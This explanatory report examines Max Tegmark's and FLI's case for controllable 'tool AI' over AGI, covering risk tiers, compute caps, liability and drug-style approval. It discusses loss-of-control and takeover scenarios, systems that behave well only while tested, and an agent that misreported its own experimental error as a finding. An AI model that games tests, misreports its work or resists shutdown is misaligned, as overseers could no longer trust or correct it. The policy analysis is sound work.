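# Max Tegmark's case for controllable "tool AI" instead of AGI

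## The proposal and its argument against a race to AGI

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where his research group has worked on AI safety since 2017. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has tried since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. In October 2024, while president of FLI, he began to argue for "tool AI", by which he means AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He wants governments to allow all tool AI that meets national safety standards. He opposes building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, until its makers can show that it stays under control. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people at essentially all such tasks.

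Much of this case dates from 2023, when FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. That October, Tegmark (2023) told US senators in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* that narrow systems and controllable general-purpose systems could supply nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of. He proposed denying licences to uncontrollable systems, by which he meant superintelligence, and putting the burden of proof on developers. He warned that a country that "won" the race to build such systems might lose its security and possibly cause human extinction.

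### Tools and agents in 2012

The phrase "tool AI" predates Tegmark's use of it and once had a narrower meaning. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that hoped to build a "Friendly" AI whose goals would be safe for humanity. Readers discussed the part on tools separately, under the title *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. In his scheme, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then reports that action to a person in a readable form, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky argued that a program that only reports has no overarching want, and so no reason to trick anybody. He thought AGI itself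 could run this way and would be far safer if it did.

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gave the institute's response. It recast his tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", where an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had argued earlier that even such a system needs goals to decide how to think. Several commenters had the more practical worry that anyone with the tool would need to do little more to have the agent.

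Tegmark defines a tool by whether people can control it, whereas Karnofsky defined it by whether it advises rather than acts. Tegmark therefore counts a self-driving car as a tool, but not the AGI now in prospect. Karnofsky had already considered the race that concerns Tegmark. When people objected that some team would build an agent anyway to get ahead of the others, he answered that a programmer who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of short-sighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He did not work out what those measures would be if governments were the ones racing.

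### The argument of *The Hopium Wars*

Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars* (2024) against the entente strategy, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had set out shortly before. Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use military superiority as a threat and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991". Tegmark reads "scaling quickly" as racing to build AGI, and he thinks the plan fails regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical views, because AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

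Tegmark's argument depends on AGI arriving before a way to control it, not on the date it arrives. He does cite forecasts. In 2024 the prediction site Metaculus put a weak form of AGI at 2027, and several heads of laboratories and leading academics thought AGI likely within 5 to 15 years. But he spends most of his effort on the problem of control. He says researchers have two traditional routes. They can find a way to control something much smarter than themselves, for instance by formal verification (a computer-checked proof that a program meets a written specification), or they can give it goals that match humanity's interests and that survive as it improves itself. He sees no prospect of either. Most work called alignment trains language models not to say bad things but doesn't address their underlying goals, which he compares to training a committed Nazi to hide his views. He also expects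 the first AGI to be a hybrid, a language model with long-term memory, code compilers and databases attached, and he thinks there is almost no research on controlling hybrids.

Tegmark then challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He says any company that claims to have a secret plan is lying, because it would publish the plan so that a competitor's AGI would be under control if the competitor won the race.

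Readers on the forum LessWrong responded to his challenge. One of them, Noosphere89, proposed training a system on large synthetic datasets about human values before it becomes capable enough to fool its evaluators. Another, Bogdan, pointed to sketches of plans that other researchers had already published. Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that the plan contained no theorems, proofs or quantitative bounds on risk, though society requires such bounds for aeroplanes and nuclear reactors. Their absence is a good reason not to launch an AGI based on the plan, but it is much weaker evidence that control will come too late. For that claim, Tegmark relies on his own knowledge of the field. A commenter who agreed with most of the essay argued that some of these plans might work, so the race to AGI isn't clearly a suicide race.

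Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either one builds AGI, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and then both will cut corners on safety.

Tegmark's alternative begins with national safety standards. The United States, China and nearly every other country adopted standards for drugs, aircraft and food to serve their own people, without waiting for a treaty. He argues that each can do the same for AI and stop its own companies from building something that would disempower its government. International agreement would come later, as it did with drugs and aircraft, when regulators began to compare notes and harmonise rules to make exporting easier. The United States and China would then both have a reason to press other countries to adopt similar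 standards, so that no company could avoid them by moving to a country with a weak or corrupt government.

Under Tegmark's proposal, tool AI goes "full steam ahead", while AGI is treated like an unapproved drug. Companies can profit from AGI only once they can control it, which gives them a commercial reason to work on control. The restriction covers developing potentially uncontrollable AGI as well as releasing it. Tegmark thinks AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for, if necessary, because he expects tools to deliver nearly everything people want from AI in the meantime.

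### Does self-interest suffice?

Even if AGI would be a disaster for us, whether we hold back depends on what the other side does. A small game with hypothetical numbers illustrates this.

Two states each choose to race or to abstain. If both abstain, each gets 70, the value of a prosperous world with tool AI. If one state wins with controllable AGI, it gets 100 and its rival gets 20. If anyone builds AGI and loses control of it, both get 0. Let c be the chance that AGI proves controllable. When both race, each wins half the time, so each state's expected value is c × (½ × 100 + ½ × 20) = 60c.

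| Payoff to one state | Rival abstains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It abstains** | 70 | 20c |
| **It races** | 100c | 60c |

If the rival races, racing yields 60c and abstaining yields 20c, so racing is better for any c above zero. If the rival abstains, racing yields 100c and abstaining yields a guaranteed 70, so racing is better only if c exceeds 0.7.

For any c between zero and 0.7, each state does best by copying the other. Whether both are abstaining or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone, though both are far better off if both abstain. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Abstaining is the better bet for a state if it thinks the probability p that its rival will abstain is greater than 4c/(7 − 6c). That threshold is 50 per cent when c is 0.5, about 23 per cent when c is 0.3, and about 6 per cent when c is 0.1.

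This is more favourable to Tegmark than it may seem, because a government that shares his pessimism about control needs very little trust in its rival to abstain. But both governments must be pessimistic. If one puts c at 0.8, it will race whatever its rival does, and the more worried rival's best reply is then to race as well.

Self-interest could be enough without any assurance if a race makes control much less likely, a possibility raised by Tegmark's remark about cutting corners. Suppose that c is the chance of control when one state builds AGI alone, and that a second racer lowers it to d. Joining the race is then worth 60d and staying out is worth 20c, so staying out is better if d is less than a third of c. If a lone developer had a 30 per cent chance of keeping control, competition would have to lower that to less than 10 per cent. It might, but Tegmark doesn't estimate how much a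 race would lower the chance of control, and this part of his case needs such an estimate.

The result also depends on the 20 assigned to a Chinese victory. Noosphere89 suggested that people who favour the entente fear permanent authoritarianism more than loss of control. For someone who rates a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, the 20 becomes 0, and joining a race then beats staying out however much the race reduces safety, as long as some chance of control remains. Tegmark replied that building AGI would still be crazy without a convincing plan to control it, and that both powers could carry on with controllable AI under today's mutual deterrence. The second point holds if both stay out, but it wouldn't reassure a government that expects the other to build AGI.

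### Objections from the comments

Some of the essay's readers made the same objection. One argued that the United States could rationally race even if an AGI takeover were highly likely, provided it was confident that China would race regardless. This commenter thought the important questions were how likely takeover is and how China would respond to American restraint, and that Tegmark had made no progress on either. Another, Akash, favoured good-faith efforts at coordination but asked what Tegmark would recommend if compelling evidence emerged that China refused to cooperate.

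Tegmark argued that the US and China would each abstain from building AGI without an agreement between them, because neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in letting a company disempower it. He said that any leaders who don't yet behave this way haven't understood the payoffs, and he blamed a well-funded disinformation campaign like those for tobacco and leaded gasoline. He added that China's leaders seemed, if anything, more worried about extinction than Western leaders were. Noosphere89 considered this fairly weak evidence.

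This reply amounts to setting c to zero in the game. If c is exactly zero, Tegmark is right, because abstaining never does worse than racing. But the people he needs to persuade, whom Akash was asking about, don't believe c is zero.

Another commenter objected that either country could enforce strict standards on consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI in a military laboratory. Self-interest would then work only if each side could trust the other to apply its standards everywhere, which takes international cooperation, or if everyone knew that AGI was very likely to be uncontrollable, which is already in dispute. This objection seems correct, and it reverses Tegmark's order of events, because some inspection has to come before restraint, or at least along with it. One participant thought an AI pause would be much harder to verify than a nuclear one and proposed automated monitoring,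 in which parties with a common concern share their own reports on it with each other.

Tegmark's warnings might even encourage people who believe they could build an AGI in a sealed laboratory and study it there before deciding whether to deploy it. A commenter pointed out that these people would want one to study even more if it were dangerous, to learn what a rival might soon have. Only evidence that the system would escape the laboratory would deter them.

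Restraint might also not last. Nathan, another commenter, expected algorithms and hardware to keep improving even if every large training run stopped. Nathan estimated that within ten years an AGI capable of improving itself would come within reach of small private data centres, then of home servers and finally of ordinary personal computers. To prevent this, governments would have to confiscate machines above a certain power, block encrypted traffic and inspect one another's secret military sites. Nathan did not believe that any government would go that far, however frightened. The ten-year figure is a guess, but the difficulty doesn't depend on it. Over a wait of "another couple of decades", the race could grow from two states to thousands of participants, and joint pressure from Washington and Beijing on other governments would do little to stop someone with a private server.

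### From AGI to a "new species"

At the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2024, Tegmark called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*. He also repeated that no government, including China's, has an incentive to build something that takes away its power. In a later post on LessWrong, he wrote that people who work on AI safety are split, and that one camp believes superintelligence is inevitable and therefore wants its own side to get there first, safely. The entente strategy rests on the same reasoning, though in this camp's version the side is sometimes a company instead of a country.

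On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short public appeal. The statement opens with the "health and prosperity" that AI tools may bring, then calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Early signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have signed.

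FLI released a poll with the call for a prohibition. The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now dated March 2026 on FLI's website, quotes Tegmark as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't quite support him, because although only 5% of respondents backed the status quo of unregulated development, people who want regulation may still want to win the race. A better measure of opposition is the 64% who wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

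In March 2026 a coalition of religious groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations followed with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The coalition ratified its 33 principles in New Orleans, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, by then FLI's president and chief executive, spoke for the institute. The signatories repeat the call for a prohibition on superintelligence and contrast "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" with a race to replace people. They would forbid systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. They also want independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system whose controllability is not obvious.

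Tegmark also focused on self-copying in the autumn of 2026. In an interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, which InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026) reported in Ukrainian, he said that people should think of superintelligence as a new species and not simply as a tool. He defined a species as something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself. He said that AI can already copy itself, and that robots more capable than people could clear land, build factories and manufacture more robots. He fears conflicting needs more than malice. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres and the residents objected, the robots might treat them as an obstacle, much as people treat ants. He also cited a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which, he said, AI agents had found one another in chats, cooperated, suspected each other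 of cheating and quarrelled. The Future of Life Institute returned to the theme in a November podcast episode with him, *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*.

The species comparison restates the 2024 argument. Tegmark had already attributed the idea of a smarter-than-human species to Alan Turing in *The Hopium Wars*, and he spoke of a "digital species" in Lisbon a month later. The comparison vividly explains why a government might expect to lose control, but it gives that government no new way to find out what its rival is doing. Neither the 2025 statement nor the declaration contains one.

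The public campaign has changed the proposal in two other ways. It adds strong public buy-in as a condition, so a proof of safety would no longer be enough by itself. The prohibition also now begins at superintelligence, where Tegmark had drawn his line in 2023, whereas the 2024 essay held back AGI as well. The campaign's statement would therefore let a company build a system that only matched people at every cognitive task, which would have had to wait under the essay's terms.

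## How the proposal separates tools from AGI

A rule that allows tools but holds back AGI must distinguish between them. Tegmark's definition in *The Hopium Wars* requires only that a tool be controllable and useful, and doesn't limit how capable or independent it may be. An AGI that its makers could control would therefore count as a tool.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025) keeps control as the criterion but varies how much evidence of it a developer must supply. It defines tool AI as AI that people can control with a degree of assurance that matches its risk tier. The five tiers run from RT0 to RT4. AGI belongs in RT3, where the developer must prove mathematically that people can control the system, so an AGI with such a proof would again count as tool AI.

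A month later, in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) based the distinction on the machine's properties. He defines tools as systems that do not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and adds that their makers must still engineer enough control to match their capability. The essay gives his own views, which he considers compatible with FLI's official position.

If a company built an AGI and proved that it would always obey and shut down on command, Tegmark and FLI would have to call it a tool. Under Aguirre's definition, it would still have all three properties and so lie inside the overlap. Aguirre allows for "strictly controllable" systems that are quite general and powerful, but he wants people to stay centrally involved in what such systems do and to make the key decisions. An AGI that ran a business by itself for a month would fail that condition, even if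 it could be reliably shut down.

Aguirre thinks humanity may one day choose to build such a machine, after wide discussion and with a much better science of AI. So his disagreement with Tegmark is partly about a word, but it is also practical. In 2024 Tegmark asked companies only to solve a technical problem, whereas Aguirre also wants a collective decision, which the public campaign later called for too.

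### Three factors and five tiers

FLI suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and grades a system on autonomy, generality and intelligence, the A-G-I factors. Its examples include Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to play many different games; and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Factor | A system is strong in it if | Examples | Counterexamples |
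|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | it does long tasks or complex real-world actions with little human supervision | self-driving cars, robots, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| **Generality** | it has a wide scope, does things nobody specifically trained it to do, and learns new tasks well | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
| **Intelligence** | it matches human experts at what it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

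The tier depends on the number of strong factors, except for RT4, which depends only on computing power. This is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

| Tier | Trigger | Duties before training | Duties before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RT0** | No strong factor | None | None |
| **RT1** | One strong factor | None | National authorities audit the system, with testers attacking it both from outside and with access to its internals |
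| **RT2** | Two strong factors | The developer registers with its national authority | Authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| **RT3** | Three strong factors | The national authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal verification covering controllability, cybersecurity, resistance to misuse and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
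| **RT4** | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

Aguirre gives nearly the same table in an appendix, but at RT3 he requires a safety case where FLI requires formal verification. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. Under Aguirre's table, it must show that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level, and it must also cover alignment with human values, which FLI does not list. Test results and statistics could support a safety case, whereas formal verification needs a theorem about the actual program. An AGI could therefore meet Aguirre's requirements without meeting FLI's.

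He is also more lenient at RT1, where he would require a safety case only for some risks and uses. But his test of autonomy is stricter, because he counts what a system "can easily be made to perform" as well as what it already does.

### Placing real systems

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) puts AlphaFold in RT1 because it outdoes any human at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is also in RT1, for its generality, since it could attempt almost anything but was inaccurate and reasoned poorly. FLI puts o3 in RT2 because it is general and also shows human-level reasoning and can answer PhD-level science questions.

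GPT-4 is in RT1 under the same tests. Its developer would not have had to notify anyone before training it, even though FLI's 2023 letter had asked laboratories to pause at that level. MuZero, a program that plays games, is strong in generality and intelligence, so it is in the same tier as o3 and needs an approved bound on its risk of major harm. A virology system as narrow and passive as AlphaFold would get only an RT1 audit, though Aguirre says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier. The factors were meant to measure how hard a system is to control, which can differ greatly from how much damage its user could do.

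FLI chose its examples before the agents of late 2026 existed, so the classification of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra here is this report's own, based on FLI's tests. OpenAI advertises that Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data, create websites, and install and test software autonomously. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scores 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. These capabilities are enough for strong autonomy and strong generality. Whether Astra belongs in RT2 or RT3 then depends on whether it also has strong intelligence, which is much harder to settle.

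FLI's treatment of o3 suggests that the answer is yes. If good reasoning and PhD-level answers were enough in early 2025, the best models of late 2026 should qualify easily. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's rival to Astra, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, where AGI means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He still finds important areas where it falls well behind people.

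Tests of real work suggest the opposite. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published results for six models on tasks from its own staff's work, graded by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six met that standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders in an earlier round in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Work that scores this well can still contain serious mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor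 Automation*, human evaluators judged the work of Fable 5, an earlier Claude model, to be at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of freelance projects. The best agent had managed 2.5% when the benchmark first appeared.

Epoch's result of no passes is a little harsher than it should be, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. The larger difficulty is that FLI requires expert performance across "a broad range of tasks" without saying how broad, or whether an exam answer counts as much as a finished piece of work. GPT-6 Astra is in RT3 under the o3 precedent, so its maker needs a formal proof of control. Under Epoch's standard for employees, which a company with a product to release would presumably cite, it is in RT2 and needs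 a numerical bound on risk.

### Caps, chips and liability

Aguirre wants a cap on computation as a backstop because it can be applied without judging a system's intelligence. He starts the caps at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a model of that kind can keep pace with human reading and writing on 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Models that reason at length need far more. Aguirre estimates that o3 would have needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, right at his cap, to match a competent person's speed on the puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Either limit would hardly affect narrow scientific systems. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, according to *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in the essay *Keep The Future Human*.

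The chips would help enforce the caps. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, could work out roughly where a chip is by timing its signed replies, since no signal travels faster than light. The governor could also limit the size of a cluster by restricting which other chips each chip can connect to. It could license computation in small amounts, so that withholding the next licence would switch a model off. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because few companies are involved. ASML alone makes the machines that etch AI chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips.

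This partly provides the inspection that Tegmark's essay lacked. In Aguirre's example, the United States first asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap, and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't follow. It then negotiates with China and other chipmaking countries to set up an agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would receive reports directly from the hardware. A government that feared a secret project would have evidence to check, provided that its rival put the same controls on its own chips.

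According to Aguirre, no trained model had reached 10²⁷ FLOP as of March 2025. Public data do not settle whether a released model has passed that figure since. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether any developer will reach it before June 2027, and plans to rely on Epoch AI's estimates if developers make no statement. But Epoch AI says developers gave too little information about several models for a direct estimate. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, charts Epoch's figures up to August 2026 and warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed models remain uncertain. Aguirre's plan would require developers to report all training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and without such a rule outsiders can't tell who is over the cap.

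Aguirre's way of counting would also put more models over the cap than the usual one. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, his method adds the larger model's training compute to the small model's total. If the larger model took 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the small one took 3 × 10²⁶, each would be under the cap on its own, but the small model's total would be 1.1 × 10²⁷, which is over it.

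A fixed cap on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, the computation needed to equal a model at the cap after t years is 10²⁷ / 2.5ᵗ FLOP. After about two and a half years, it would be 10²⁶, the highest threshold Aguirre suggests for exempting small models from his strictest liability rules. After three years, it would be about 6.4 × 10²⁵, only about three times what GPT-4 used. The rate for general models may differ, but Aguirre concedes that if it is the same, a cap won't be useful for very long.

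He answers that the international agency could lower the cap. There would also be pressure to raise it. Epoch AI points out that regulators who use a computation threshold must either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Lowering the cap would restrict more companies every year, including many that had broken no rule when they bought their chips.

Governments could introduce the liability rules soonest. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force, and Aguirre doubts there is that much time. He wants legislators to declare that building or running a highly autonomous, general and capable system is "abnormally dangerous". Its makers would then face strict liability, which means they would pay for the harm it does even if no one can show they were at fault. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence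 or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

Developers could escape to ordinary, fault-based liability through any of several safe harbours:

- The system is weak, meaning below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited scope.
- It is passive, so that even after modest modification it can do little without direct human involvement.
- It used less than a tenth of the capped computation, or some lower threshold.
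- Its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

For most of these, the developer would need an agency or accredited auditor to approve a safety case. Aguirre hopes that companies will then choose not to build full AGI until they can make it trustworthy, because their own leaders would bear the risk. He does not think liability is the right way to prevent large-scale harm to the public, and it clearly isn't enough for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth or leaves no functioning courts. So he also wants judges to be able to halt dangerous projects, and regulation to take over later.

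### The trouble with "controllable"

A reader of *The Hopium Wars* asked Tegmark about the many arguments that tool AI is not really safer than other AI, because a system built as a tool may still seek power as a means to its goals. Tegmark replied that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so a system without a quantitative guarantee of control would not meet the standards and its maker could not release it. This doesn't answer the reader's question, because defining tool AI as controllable doesn't show whether people can control very capable tools.

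The definition is reasonable as a rule for regulators, though. "Approved drug" is circular in the same way, which does no harm because trials decide which drugs qualify. Tegmark puts the burden of proof on the company, and the approval system would determine how a company could meet it.

The circularity is a bigger problem for his claim that tools can provide nearly all of AI's benefits, because that claim depends on which systems would qualify as tools. Under FLI's standards, o3 would qualify only with an approved bound on its risk of major harm. If developers can't produce such bounds for general models, "full steam ahead" would apply to AlphaFold and to chatbots of about GPT-4's ability, but not to those chatbots' successors.

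The same reader complained that the label was confusing. Most people think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own, and Karnofsky had earlier used the word in that sense. Tegmark's tools include agents, as long as somebody controls them, so the reader thought he had merely renamed what the field already calls safe, aligned or controllable AI. "Tool AI" does mean the same as "controllable AI", but not quite the same as "aligned AI". Aguirre distinguishes obedient systems from "sovereign" ones, which act mainly on their own goals but for the common good. A benevolent sovereign AI would be aligned, and perhaps safe, but it would not be a tool, because nobody could overrule it. The label therefore reflects a choice about what kind of AI to build.

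General assistants are hard to classify. Another reader objected that a harmless superassistant could write catastrophic code if someone simply asked it to. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted superassistants, but said they would allow more limited ones that could still be very helpful. FLI's tiers would put an expert-level assistant that only answers questions in RT2. But under FLI's test of autonomy, it could stay there only until a customer connected it to software that let it act.

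Aguirre's test would catch that assistant earlier, because it counts autonomy that someone could easily add. He also admits that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Together, these points would put most expert-level assistants in RT3, leaving RT2 with few of the smart, general, passive "oracles" from which he expects "huge utility".

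Keep The Future Human suggests some ways to keep tool AI out of RT3. Developers could train models with deliberately weak planning ability, or build oracles that avoid questions about what to do. They could also combine several components, none of them close to AGI, into a system that people can monitor and understand. The essay describes such a system as highly general and capable as a whole, so it would stay out of RT3 only as long as people kept making the decisions.

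## Approval before release, on the model of drug regulation

Whatever tier a system belongs to, Tegmark wants the company to produce evidence that people can control it and independent experts to judge that evidence. He explained the procedure in a November 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, which the podcaster Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. A drug company runs a clinical trial, measures the benefits and counts how often each side effect occurs. Experts with no money at stake then decide whether the drug would do the public more good than harm. Tegmark proposes an "FDA for AI", modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. The law would name harms that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrowing the government. The company could use any design and methods, but the experts would reject its product until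 the company showed that these harms were unlikely enough.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody understands a system well, because such a system goes on sale if a regulator has to prove it dangerous and stays in the laboratory if the company has to prove it safe. Tegmark expects the prospect of profit to lead the top AI companies to spend more on safety. He puts their current spending at about 1%, far below what drug makers spend on trials and safety.

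### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

Tegmark gets his main example wrong, in a way that hurts his case. He told Ball that American women took thalidomide for morning sickness and that more than a hundred thousand American babies were born without arms or legs as a result. In fact the FDA kept thalidomide off the US market. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application from 1960, found the evidence of safety too weak and kept sending the application back until the company gave up. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

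The true story supports approval before release better than the one Tegmark told. For much of that time Kelsey's main worry was nerve damage in the people taking the drug, so she stopped a disaster she had not specifically foreseen. Her power came from the law of the time, under which a new drug could go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. If Kelsey had only been able to read the file and comment, Americans would have taken thalidomide too.

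Tegmark's figures for nuclear reactors conflict. In its 2025 safety standards, the Future of Life Institute puts the highest permitted risk of a meltdown at one in a million per year. In the debate, Tegmark said the law sets it at one in 10,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is the difference between a meltdown every 10,000 years and one every century. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used one in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to the core and one in a million for a large release of radioactivity, so the debate's figure is the right one for a meltdown. Both figures are goals that guide the commission's decisions, not statutory limits.

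Aviation has a stricter numerical standard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers calculate this figure from the failure rates of parts, since no manufacturer flies a billion hours to measure it. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Reactor designers make similar calculations.

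### Why testing can't supply the numbers

An AI company without such a calculation would have to rely on tests. Suppose a system causes harm with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need this chance to be at most 5%. That requires np to be at least ln 20, or about 3, so they need at least about 3/p trials, all without harm.

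If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a given side effect, the trial rules out only rates above one in 1,000. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

Three million trials are feasible for software, since 10,000 copies of a model could finish them in 200 hours at 40 minutes each. But one major harm per million tasks is a poor standard for a product that people use constantly. If they give it a billion tasks a day, it could meet that standard and still cause a thousand major harms a day. Showing that it meets a limit like the one for reactors, of one in a million per year, would require three million years of ordinary use without a failure.

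The trials also have to resemble real use. Attackers search for the rare request that works rather than picking requests at random. A capable system may also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, in which case three million clean results would show little beyond how it behaves in tests. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a pill acts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. For some harms, including the overthrow of a government, a failed trial would itself cause the disaster.

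AI companies also can't use the engineers' method, because nobody knows how to divide a large neural network into parts with known and independent failure rates. The Future of Life Institute says there are many promising approaches to quantitative guarantees, but none has yet produced a guarantee that a company could submit for approval.

### Deploying the code instead of the network

Tegmark's own answer, set out with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in *Provably safe systems* (2023), is to stop deploying the neural network itself. The two accept that tests can reveal problems but never prove there are none. They propose using neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then having AI write these up as ordinary software with a proof that it meets a specification. Computer hardware would check the proof and would not run anything without one. They compare this to the FDA,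 except that chips would enforce the rules.

Nobody would need to understand the software or the proof. Finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, but checking one is quick, and one existing checker is only 300 lines of Python. Even an untrustworthy AI could write the proof, because a sound checker would reject any purported proof of a false theorem. The search is also much easier if the proof can be split into parts. If the AI can find the two halves of a proof of length 2n separately, it searches 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ possibilities instead of 2²ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million instead of a trillion.

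Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that no other approach can guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may find it. This argument holds for the machine as described mathematically. But a proof may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the machine has a flaw. A real machine can also behave differently from its mathematical description.

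The plan depends on getting a network's knowledge out in readable form. Tegmark and Omohundro think networks are powerful because of how they learn, and that ordinary code could do the same work afterwards. Either the AI would write down what it knows, or a second AI would examine the first one's internals and translate them. They admit that the first route may need an AI already at AGI level, which some researchers would consider too late. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. He compared cats, which can't code, with people, who can write down a modest fraction of what they know. If he is right, more capable systems would be easier to control in this respect. The comparison supports his conjecture only weakly, because people still can't write a face-recognition program by inspecting how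 they recognise faces.

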